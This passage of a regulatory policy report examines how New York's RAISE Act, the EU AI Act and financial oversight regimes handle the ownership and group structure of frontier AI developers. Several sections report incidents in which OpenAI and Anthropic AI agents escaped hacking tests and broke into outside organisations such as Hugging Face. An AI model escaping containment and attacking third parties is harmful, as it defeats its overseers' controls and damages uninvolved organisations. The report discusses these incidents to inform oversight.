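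It is unclear whether the public will be able to see the ownership lists. DIGIT must publish only the names of the developers that have filed. But the Act does not exempt disclosure statements from New York's Freedom of Information Law, although it does exempt reports of safety incidents and assessments of the risk from a developer's internal use of its models. A journalist could therefore request a statement. The developer might argue that its list of investors is a trade secret, and DFS or a court would have to decide.

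### Which owners developers must name

The rule on owners depends on whether the developer is private or listed. If the developer or its "ultimate parent" is private, the statement lists everyone who beneficially owns an interest of 5% or more, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent trades on a stock market, the list covers only current owners of 50% or more. On the most natural reading, the four developers come out as follows:

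| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Probable entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | 5%, with former owners | The OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and any other investor that has reached 5% |
| Anthropic | Listed since November | 50% | The founders' company, if votes count; otherwise nobody |
| xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit | Part of a company listed since June | 50% | Elon Musk, if votes count and he has at least half of them; otherwise nobody, or only SpaceX |
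| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed group | 50% | Alphabet, if the developer is one of its subsidiaries |

OpenAI's list would be the most useful of the four, because no prospectus gives the same information. It still might not show who controls the company, since Microsoft's 27% and the foundation's 26% would both qualify, and the statute doesn't require OpenAI to say that only the foundation appoints the board. If OpenAI goes public in 2027 as planned, neither stake would reach the new threshold, and the company could file a blank list even though the foundation still controlled it.

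Going public can remove useful names from the register. As a private company, Anthropic would have had to disclose Amazon, with roughly 9%, and probably FTX's affiliate Alameda as a former owner. But Anthropic went public six weeks before the Act takes effect, so the 50% threshold applies instead. SpaceX's listing likewise removed the need to disclose Valor, which had held about 7.3% of the company.

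The legislature presumably set the higher threshold because a listed company already tells the public about its main shareholders. DIGIT's staff can read that list in a prospectus, and a second copy would add little. But neither the federal reports on 5% holders nor New York's register would show Amazon increasing its non-voting stake in Anthropic, so DIGIT would have to rely on Anthropic's own filings.

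The wording also fits subsidiaries badly. A company that Alphabet wholly owns is arguably "closely held", because it has one shareholder, but its ultimate parent is listed, so on a literal reading both thresholds would apply. Listing Alphabet twice would do no harm, but the statute does not make clear whether the 5% rule then extends to Alphabet's own large shareholders, who own part of the developer indirectly. The statute also refers to "such owner" where it seems to mean the developer, and does not define "ultimate parent".

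### Whether 50.1% of the votes is a 50% interest

Anthropic's founders have a company that holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters but owns almost none of the business. The Act doesn't define "interest" or "beneficially own", so Anthropic could reasonably file an empty list of owners or one that includes the founders' company.

The wording slightly favours the blank list. The legislature defined an affiliate in terms of control, but in section 1428 it referred to owning an interest, which suggests that it meant a share of the company itself. Other rules treat ownership and control separately. American banks must identify anyone who owns 25% or more of the equity in a corporate customer, and one person with significant responsibility for managing or directing it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).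 New York's legislature could have added a similar control test to section 1428 but did not.

But the register is for a safety regulator, which wants to know who can tell a developer to release or delay a model, and votes are a better guide to that than a right to profits. American securities law also treats the power to vote a share as a form of beneficial ownership. Even under that definition, the founders' company beneficially owns only one of roughly 13 billion shares, and someone must still decide whether its interest is one share or 50.1%.

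If 50.1% of the votes makes the founders' company Anthropic's ultimate parent, that parent is private, and the 5% rule would apply after all. Anthropic would then have to name its former large owners and Amazon. Anthropic could answer that its own shares trade publicly, so the 50% rule also applies and should prevail. The statute does not give either rule priority.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, but it would be missing from the register under almost any reading of the Act because it has no economic stake and no general share of the votes. The seven founders would also be missing unless one of them held half of the founders' company or DIGIT asked who owned that company.

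DIGIT can still learn about Anthropic's whole arrangement from the prospectus. The problem would matter more at a private developer with similarly unusual shares, which might not have to list an investor with special voting rights but only 4% of the equity. DIGIT could avoid this by using a form with separate lines for equity, votes and the right to appoint directors.

### What the Act does not ask about the group

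Section 1428 covers a developer's owners but does not require the developer to list its subsidiaries or sister companies. A completed statement therefore need not mention such a company, even if it holds copies of the model's weights, employs the safety team or owns the data centre. The section also does not cover loans, guarantees or contracts between members of the group, or the developer's cash, debts and revenue.

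SpaceX's AI unit rents chips financed separately through the Valor companies and Saturn Funding Trust, the vehicle for the larger deal. The statute would not require SpaceX to report either, because neither owns SpaceX. Nor would it require Meta to mention Hyperion or Anthropic to disclose its $900.9 billion of spending commitments. These facts are all public because the companies are listed, but most of the equivalent facts about OpenAI are not.

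DFS asks for considerably more in other industries it regulates. Its rules, as published on the legal website Justia, require applicants for a virtual currency licence to provide a current financial statement for themselves and, where applicable, for their principal officers and shareholders, along with a projected balance sheet and income statement for the following year. Insurers send DFS reports on risks throughout their groups. The department therefore has staff who know how to interpret corporate structures, though DIGIT may have to compete for their time.

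The narrow list has a reasonable defence. The Act concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, and most of a large company's subsidiaries have no bearing on these. A new office with few staff could spend months on Alphabet's corporate structure and learn nothing about the safety of Gemini. A short list also gives developers less reason to fight the law. But these arguments only justify limiting the questions about affiliates. DIGIT could ask just about those that train, store or run a frontier model, or supply the computing for it, and most developers could answer in a page or two.

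Some information about affiliates might reach DIGIT through the Act's safety filings. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that covers its internal governance and the protection of its weights. It must also send DIGIT a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. DFS guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each quarter to do this, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer should mention a sister company's access to its weights in the summary if it thinks that access is dangerous, but it would have nothing to summarise if it had never considered the question.

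### Whether a group could avoid the Act

The Act counts affiliates only in its revenue test, which works well against groups that keep their revenue in a separate company from the one that trains models. Suppose that Alder Holdings, the invented group, owned Alder AI, which trains models and sells nothing, and Alder Apps, which sells software worth $2 billion a year. Alder AI would be a large frontier developer despite having no revenue of its own. Being an affiliate would not by itself give Alder Apps any duties under the Act.

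A developer with no products and no controlling parent would count as a frontier developer but not a large one, even if it had spent $1 billion on computing. It would have to report safety incidents and publish basic information about its models, but would not have to register or name its owners. The attorney general's penalties also apply only to large developers. The first version of the Act, with its $100 million spending test, would have covered such a company in full. The present test misses some young developers that depend heavily on outside investors, and DIGIT might learn more from their ownership than from Google's.

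Whether a group could shed duties by moving work between its companies depends on what it moved:

- **Part of the training.** Alder AI uses 8 × 10^25 computing operations on a model, and a sister company uses another 4 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer unless the state can show that they acted in concert.
- **Later changes to a model.** Alder AI trains the whole model and gives a copy to Alder Apps, which removes some safeguards with a small amount of further training. Alder Apps could argue that it isn't a frontier developer, because its own computing was far below the threshold.
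- **Ownership of a model.** Alder AI sells the finished model to Alder Apps. Alder AI must renew its disclosure statement, because a transfer of ownership triggers renewal, and it remains a frontier developer because it did the training. The buyer trained nothing and would not have to register. A licence or an unrecorded copy would not trigger renewal at all.

The sister company's use of the model would still be hard to hide under the Act. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a "third party", a term the legislature did not define. If Alder Apps is a third party, Alder AI must publish a transparency report by the time it hands over the model, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. If Alder Apps is not a third party, its use looks like internal use, and any assessment of the risk should be in the quarterly summary. To avoid both duties, Alder AI would have to argue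 that its sister was neither a third party nor part of itself. The Act leaves room for that argument because it refers to the developer's own internal use and not its group's, but few companies would want to make it to a regulator.

A whole group would struggle to avoid the Act while selling a frontier model to New Yorkers, but it could more plausibly avoid particular duties, especially for a model it never released. Nothing public indicates that any developer has reorganised itself to do so. Developers may have little reason to try, because the fine is $1,000 a day and there are no inspections.

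### Whether DIGIT could ask for more

Two sections of the Act may let DIGIT ask about affiliates. Section 1428 refers to "all the information required by the office". Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed" and consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), which contains the text, gives non-exhaustive examples such as information after a critical safety incident and copies of developers' safety frameworks.

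Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad and says that DFS, which has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, may seek a similar role in AI. If the authority is that broad, DIGIT could probably already require a group chart on its form, along with the ownership percentages and voting rights that section 1428 omits.

A developer that objected would have some decent arguments. The legislature chose what the statement must identify, and it deliberately set a higher threshold for listed companies. A rule that made Anthropic list all its 5% owners would come close to overriding that choice. The examples in section 1429 all concern safety incidents and safety plans, so a court might infer that the legislature did not have intra-group loans in mind. The section also says that DIGIT "may consider" new requirements, which is oddly weak wording for a power to impose them.

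These objections are much stronger against some questions than others. DIGIT could easily connect safety to a question about which affiliates hold model weights, or which company could cut off the developer's computing. It would have more trouble justifying a demand for each affiliate's financial accounts, because there is little evidence so far that a shortage of money leads developers to neglect their tests.

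DIGIT would also have to check the answers. An insurance commissioner can, in some circumstances, examine an affiliate's records or order a parent to produce them, but the Act gives DIGIT no express power to do either. DIGIT can punish false information in a disclosure statement, but it would first have to detect it, and BCCI's front men lied to the Federal Reserve for years before anyone found out.

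### California and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that SB 53 uses the same thresholds as New York's amended Act. SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, but it does not require developers to register or name their owners. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the law gives the responsible state agency no broad rulemaking power, so California could not easily add an ownership form without a new law.

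A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California and 72 hours to report it to New York. A change of ownership or trouble at a parent company does not trigger either deadline unless it leads to such an incident.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes it as similar to California's law, with the addition of independent audits of safety compliance. New York dropped its own audit requirement, though an auditor might discover things about a group that an ownership list would not show. For example, to check whether a developer controls access to its weights, a careful auditor would want to know whether a sister company has a copy. The audits' reach will depend on whether auditors can see affiliates' records, and a developer cannot always make its parent open them.

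### Sharing reports between states

If each state collects its own reports on the same few developers, each may see only part of what is happening, as BCCI's supervisors did. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. One such platform is the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, where state regulators keep shared records on mortgage lenders and money transmitters.

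The argument for sharing is based on what happens before a model's release. Developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Narayan cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, escaped a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A state that looked only at OpenAI's published documents would have had no reason to expect the incident.

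New York's Act already allows much of this. DIGIT may send incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments to other government bodies, after considering factors such as the severity of an incident and the risk to trade secrets. It must also consider sending them to the attorney general. Using an existing platform would be quicker and cheaper than building a new one, and financial regulators are used to handling confidential files.

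Sharing with other states presents two difficulties. First, a report that DIGIT shares is exempt under the Act from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but the Act cannot change the public-records law of the state that receives it. Insurance regulators share an enterprise risk report only with a state that protects it similarly, and DIGIT would be wise to do the same, although the Act does not require it. Second, the provision on sharing does not mention disclosure statements, though nothing forbids DIGIT to share them. If the states built a shared system, a single ownership record for each developer would be an obvious addition and would save companies from filing several.

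### The federal challenge

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the first version of the Act. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". His later policy framework called for federal law to override state rules, including those on AI development. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in April 2026 that the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

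Neither document cancels a state law; only Congress, within its constitutional powers, or a court can do that. New York has continued to prepare. It opened the portal and set up the enforcement unit in November 2026, and the National Law Review was still advising developers to be ready for 1 January.

Overriding New York's law now would leave regulators with less information about private developers' owners, because no federal register exists to replace the state's. The administration and its supporters do have a fair point about cost. Three states already have different deadlines and checks for largely the same information, and a developer could eventually face many more. A single federal register would be simpler and could cover the whole country.

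Section 1428 would probably be easier to defend in court than the rest of the Act. States have long required banks, insurers and other companies to identify their owners, whereas a rule that makes a developer publish its views on catastrophic risk could be challenged on free speech grounds. The Act also has a severability clause, so if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives. But a federal statute barring states from regulating AI development might well remove the register too, because section 1428 works by forbidding an unregistered company to develop a model.

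## Existing powers over AI providers, bank suppliers and systemic firms

DIGIT has no express power to inspect AI developers, but the European Commission has had one since August 2026, and it can extend to a model's weights and the machines that run it. The Commission has sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and others, although only the company that provides a model has to answer, not its parent or sister companies. Financial regulators can oversee important suppliers to banks, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and American authorities can place a large financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. Both powers exist to protect the financial system, and the second almost certainly does not cover AI developers.

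### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties.

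The European Commission's basic tool is a written request. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission obtain the documents that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. The request includes a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider remains responsible for the answers even if its lawyers supply them.

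If this information is not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added the details in July. Evaluators may get the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence so far points to an infringement.

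Neither New York's law nor California's gives a regulator comparable access. The EU's fines are also larger, at up to 3% of a provider's yearly worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. If the Commission fined Anthropic in December 2026, the limit would be about $140 million, based on the company's 2025 sales of roughly $4.6 billion. A month later, the limit would be based on 2026 sales, and third-quarter sales alone would raise it by more than $500 million.

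### Which company in a group is the provider

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The *Article 91* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the Act, includes this definition.

Under this definition, who counts as the provider depends partly on whose name the model carries. Gemini carries Google's name, so its provider is presumably Google, whichever subsidiary employs the researchers. If Alder Holdings had a subsidiary develop a model and then sold it under the Alder Holdings name, the parent would be the provider and would have to answer the Commission. If the subsidiary sold the model under its own name, the parent would probably have no such duty. For the same reason, the OpenAI Foundation and the company that Anthropic's founders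 own are probably not providers, even though each has great influence over a provider.

A group would find it harder to avoid the EU's rules than New York's by splitting a training run between companies, because the EU counts all the computing that went into the model rather than each company's share. If Alder AI did 8 × 10^24 operations and a sister company did another 4 × 10^24, neither company would reach the 10^25 threshold, but the model would, and whichever company brought it to market would have to comply.

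The rules cover later changes to a model less well. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies another's model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing safeguards usually takes far less, so Alder Apps could remove them without becoming the provider of a new model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

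A model used only within the group may also be exempt from the rules. The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely internally, the use is not essential to a product or service for others, and it does not affect people's rights. A research model that helps to build the next model might meet these conditions, though it might no longer do so if something went wrong.

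The Commission can still ask a provider about its affiliates if the answer bears on compliance. For example, it could ask whether a sister company holds a copy of the model's weights, because the provider has to protect them. A question about the parent's debts would be harder to justify. The provider may also not know the answer, and Article 91 gives the Commission no right to ask the parent, whereas a bank supervisor could do so under the Basel criteria. There is a similar gap for hosting infrastructure. Amazon hosts Claude but is not its provider, so Anthropic would need a contract that gives the Commission's experts access to Amazon's infrastructure.

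Since July 2026 the Act has taken more account of corporate groups, but only for AI systems, the finished products built on models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office alone now supervises a system if the system and its model come from the same corporate group. Exceptions include some systems that banks or the police provide. SpaceX owns both Grok and the coding tool Cursor, so the AI Office would supervise a Cursor product that ran on Grok. National authorities would normally supervise a Cursor product that ran on Claude.

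The AI Office also has stronger powers over these systems than over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its books and data, question its staff and seal its rooms, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the text Parliament adopted. A company that resists may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

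Articles 91 and 92 contain no power to enter premises, so the AI Office could not use them to search the office of the company that trained a group's model. It could, however, search the Dublin office of the sister company that runs the group's chatbot business. It may use whatever it finds there for any purpose of the Act, which seems to include the rules on models. A company could fairly object, though, if officials searched the chatbot business only to build a case about the model.

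### What the code of practice requires

Most providers of the most advanced models have signed a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, according to the European Commission. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and must show compliance in other ways. The code has three chapters, and the Commission says the one on safety and security is relevant only to models with systemic risk.

The chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) has no section on corporate structure. Signatories do not have to supply a chart of their group, name their owners or list their dealings with affiliates, but they must set out who is responsible for systemic risk, from the board down, and give those people enough staff, money and computing power. This commitment may matter more than a chart, because if a parent ordered a developer to halve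 its safety budget, the Commission could ask the developer whether it was still meeting the commitment, without having to show that the parent had done anything wrong.

The Commission has to examine corporate ties more closely when it chooses its own evaluators. Under the July regulation, it must consider whether an outside expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether the two have had contracts in the past year. It could ask developers much the same questions about their affiliates.

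### How the Commission has used its powers

For a year before August 2026, AI providers had duties under the EU AI Act that the Commission could not enforce, so the AI Office relied on informal talks. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than four weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. The Commission called the requests a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

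In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. It asked, among other things, whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. There is no public sign that the Commission has yet used Article 92 to evaluate a model.

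Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and most of the OpenAI agents ran on an unreleased model. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because the provider of a systemic-risk model must manage its risks during development as well as after release. But if the exemption covers everything before release, it is hard to see which duties could apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

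If the companies' reading prevails, a group could keep its most dangerous model in a research subsidiary that sells nothing, and the Commission might have no provider to question. Moving the model there would do much less to help the group avoid questioning under the Commission's reading.

### Suppliers to banks

Banks increasingly depend on a few technology companies, and an outage at one could stop payments at hundreds of banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors oversee such companies directly.

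Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to find suppliers that support important functions. They consider how many large institutions depend on each supplier and how easily those institutions could replace it. They then notify the candidates, which can object, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) describes. Each "critical" supplier gets a lead overseer from one of the three authorities, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

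The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology providers to the financial sector on 18 November 2025, in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list had 19 companies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that they include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list.

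Under DORA, the authorities count the services of a whole group together when deciding which suppliers are critical, so a supplier cannot stay off the list by spreading its contracts over several subsidiaries. Companies that supply only other members of their own financial group are exempt. The overseer can inspect a critical supplier, demand its contracts and incident reports, and ask about its subcontractors. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. If the supplier refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using it. The SEC had similar leverage over Drexel's parent through its broker subsidiary.

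An overseer could come across an AI developer as a subcontractor to a bank's supplier. A European bank that buys Claude from Amazon, for example, may have no contract with Anthropic. The overseer could ask Amazon what would happen to the bank if Claude became unavailable. Anthropic could also become a critical supplier itself if enough banks depended on it directly.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", under a 2023 law and rules that took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designates a supplier if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then set standards for the supplier's resilience. The supplier must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each important service, and the regulators can demand information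 from companies connected with it, such as members of its group. The British regime would therefore be better than the AI Act for getting answers from a sister company. But the Treasury had not designated any suppliers by January 2026, when a House of Commons committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

The American law is much older and has no designation step. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, a bank's regulator can examine certain work the bank hires another company to do, such as bookkeeping or data processing, as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the contract within 30 days. Because the power applies to the work, it arguably covers an affiliate or subcontractor that does part of it, but not a parent that only owns the supplier.

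Federal Reserve examiners used this power in 2019 when they visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia, The Wall Street Journal reported. The results of such examinations are confidential, and regulators do not publish which suppliers they examine, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have examined an AI developer. If a bank used Claude to process customers' records, regulators would have a plausible reason to examine Anthropic.

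All three regimes aim to keep financial services running. CNMV's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party service providers* (2025), a notice from Spain's securities regulator, describes DORA's objective as sound management of risk from technology suppliers. An overseer would want to know whether Google Cloud could survive a cyberattack or the loss of a data centre, but as long as the banks' systems kept working, it would have little reason to ask whether Gemini could help someone make a weapon.

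The two aims can conflict. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability in a model might want to withdraw the model within hours, but if banks used it to detect fraud, their regulators would prefer months of notice. An overseer could serve both aims by requiring the developer to keep an older model ready as a replacement. A regulator concerned only with continuity might instead discourage the withdrawal.

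### When a company counts as financial

After AIG's rescue, Congress wanted a regulator to be able to supervise large financial groups that did not own a bank. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a nonbank financial company whose distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability, if two-thirds of its voting members, including the secretary, agree. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and its subsidiaries, much as it supervises companies that own banks.

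The council has designated four such companies: AIG, General Electric's finance arm, and the insurers Prudential and MetLife. A court overturned MetLife's designation in 2016, and the council had released the other three by October 2018. It has not designated any company since then.

An AI developer would first have to qualify as financial, which under the Act means being "predominantly engaged" in financial activities such as lending, insurance, dealing in securities and managing investments. At least 85% of its revenue must come from such activities, or at least 85% of its assets must relate to them. Both tests include the company's subsidiaries.

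Anthropic fails the revenue test by a wide margin. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, essentially all of it from AI. It ended the quarter with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, which would earn about $1.3 billion a quarter at an assumed 4% a year. Even if all of that interest were added as financial revenue, it would make up only 7% of the $18.3 billion total. To reach 85%, Anthropic would need about $96 billion of financial revenue every quarter on top of its AI sales.

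Anthropic would pass the asset test if all its cash and short-term investments counted as financial assets, unless its other assets, such as equipment and unpaid customer bills, exceeded about $23 billion. A regulator would probably not count the cash and investments that way, because Anthropic holds the money to pay for computing. If it did, almost any start-up that had just raised money would be a financial company, which Congress can hardly have intended. Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their revenue from advertising, are not plausible candidates either.

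The council's guidance on designation has changed with each recent administration. In 2019 it committed to try regulating risky activities across an industry before designating a single company, and to weigh a designation's costs and benefits and the company's likelihood of failure. In 2023 it dropped these steps, which made designation easier. In March 2026 it proposed new guidance that partly reverses the 2023 change (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*). If the final version restores the 2019 steps, designations will take longer and be easier to challenge in court. The difference for AI developers is small, because the guidance governs only how the council chooses among financial companies. The 85% test is in the statute, so the council cannot waive it.

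The companies that finance AI could qualify more easily. Leasing equipment can count as a financial activity, so Saturn Funding Trust, the $40 billion vehicle for SpaceX's chips, might pass the 85% test. So might some of the investment firms behind Hyperion. The council would still have to find that their distress could endanger the financial system, and the trust is small compared with the companies the council has designated before. If the trust were designated, the Federal Reserve could examine it but would gain no authority over the company training models on its chips.

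## Proposals to supervise AI developers as groups

The Financial Stability Oversight Council cannot place an AI developer under Federal Reserve supervision, so bank-style supervision of AI would need a new law or the developers' consent. Researchers, campaigners, companies and politicians proposed several plans for it in 2025 and 2026, most of them borrowed from finance. The plans mainly concern the company that trains the models, and few deal with its parent, sister companies or largest suppliers. A supervisor could use questions from existing financial forms to cover much of what the plans leave out, but it would have to write its own questions about model weights and computing.

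### Supervisors with broad discretion

Bank supervisors do more than enforce fixed rules. Wills explains in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervision combines the power to gather private information with discretion over how to act on it. An AI supervisor could read a developer's internal documents, interview its staff and observe its meetings. If something looked wrong, it could offer informal advice, require changes, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

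Wills would start with a legal ban on certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer accepts supervision. This would give an AI regulator leverage that New York's DIGIT lacks. Insurance commissioners have similar leverage, since they can get answers from a distant parent company mainly because the parent wants its insurer to keep its licence.

Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other form of regulation would work, supervision could work, and the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

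The essay does not discuss parent companies or affiliates. A supervisor could ask a developer about them, but a parent that trained no models would not have accepted supervision. Legislators could require the parent to accept it before the developer starts training, much as insurance law requires the buyer of an insurer to promise to file enterprise risk reports.

"Dedicated continuous supervision" is a more intensive version of the same idea. Each developer would have its own team of supervisors, who would receive frequent reports, meet managers regularly and sometimes investigate a topic in depth. The argument for it is that a developer can prepare for a yearly inspection and may start using a dangerous model internally just after the inspectors leave. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

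Those teams supervised the bank's parent holding company. An AI regulator that copied this arrangement exactly would assign a team to Alphabet or SpaceX, and might learn early that the parent was short of cash. But advocates usually have in mind a team for each AI company, and a team at Alphabet could spend much of its time on advertising.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan come closer to regulating groups, because they would apply the law to companies or, in some cases, to "closely related groups of entities". They compare AI with finance rather than medicine. A drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Some of an AI developer's risks also have little to do with any one model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, an employee might sabotage a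 safety system, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safeguard. In a group, the parent company could abolish the safeguard, and a spy could steal the training method from a sister company.

They also doubt that the amount of computing used to train a model is a good guide to how dangerous it is. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by spending longer on each question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many larger models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. A company's total research spending changes more slowly, so lawmakers would not have to revise a spending threshold as often.

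Their sample legal text is narrower than their argument. It covers "an individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, and does not add up the spending of affiliates. If the invented Alder AI and its sister company Alder Apps each spent $600 million, neither would qualify on its own. Legislators could count affiliates' spending, as New York does with revenue, instead of leaving courts to treat the two as one. Their proposal also leaves open what the regulated companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting inspections like those at nuclear power stations.

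### An industry regulator modelled on FINRA

FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026, suggested a similar body for frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made his own proposal on 14 July. Three days later, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under the plan, a new body would vet the safety of models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

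The plan has not become policy. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that in September the heads of the main developers signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Some members of both parties support compulsory rules for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because government is divided.

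*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out the most detailed design, for a body that American companies would have to join if they had a model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The body would test models before anyone used them, even inside the developer. A government supervisor would approve the body's rules and could write its own if the body failed to act.

Thomas's proposal addresses corporate structure in two places. The supervisor could bring a company under supervision if it was "plainly structured to evade the rules", even if it fell below the threshold. Independent members would also outnumber industry members on the board, partly to stop companies that own shares in one another from voting as a bloc. That concern is realistic because Google competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, and Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and has its own models.

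But Thomas does not propose that members report on their parents, affiliates or finances, and copying FINRA would not produce such reports, because brokers send their section 17(h) reports on affiliates to the SEC, not to FINRA. An AI regulator would benefit from keeping that division. Under Thomas's plan, developers would lend staff to the committees that draft the rules, and a developer would be reluctant to describe its debts and supply contracts to a body where its competitors' employees worked.

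In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, argues that such a body could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it.

### Confidential filings, sector-wide monitoring and contracts

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which proposes that each large developer send the government a confidential report every quarter and another within four business days of any material change. ARI based this schedule on the quarterly and urgent reports that listed companies send the SEC. It also proposes an oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks.

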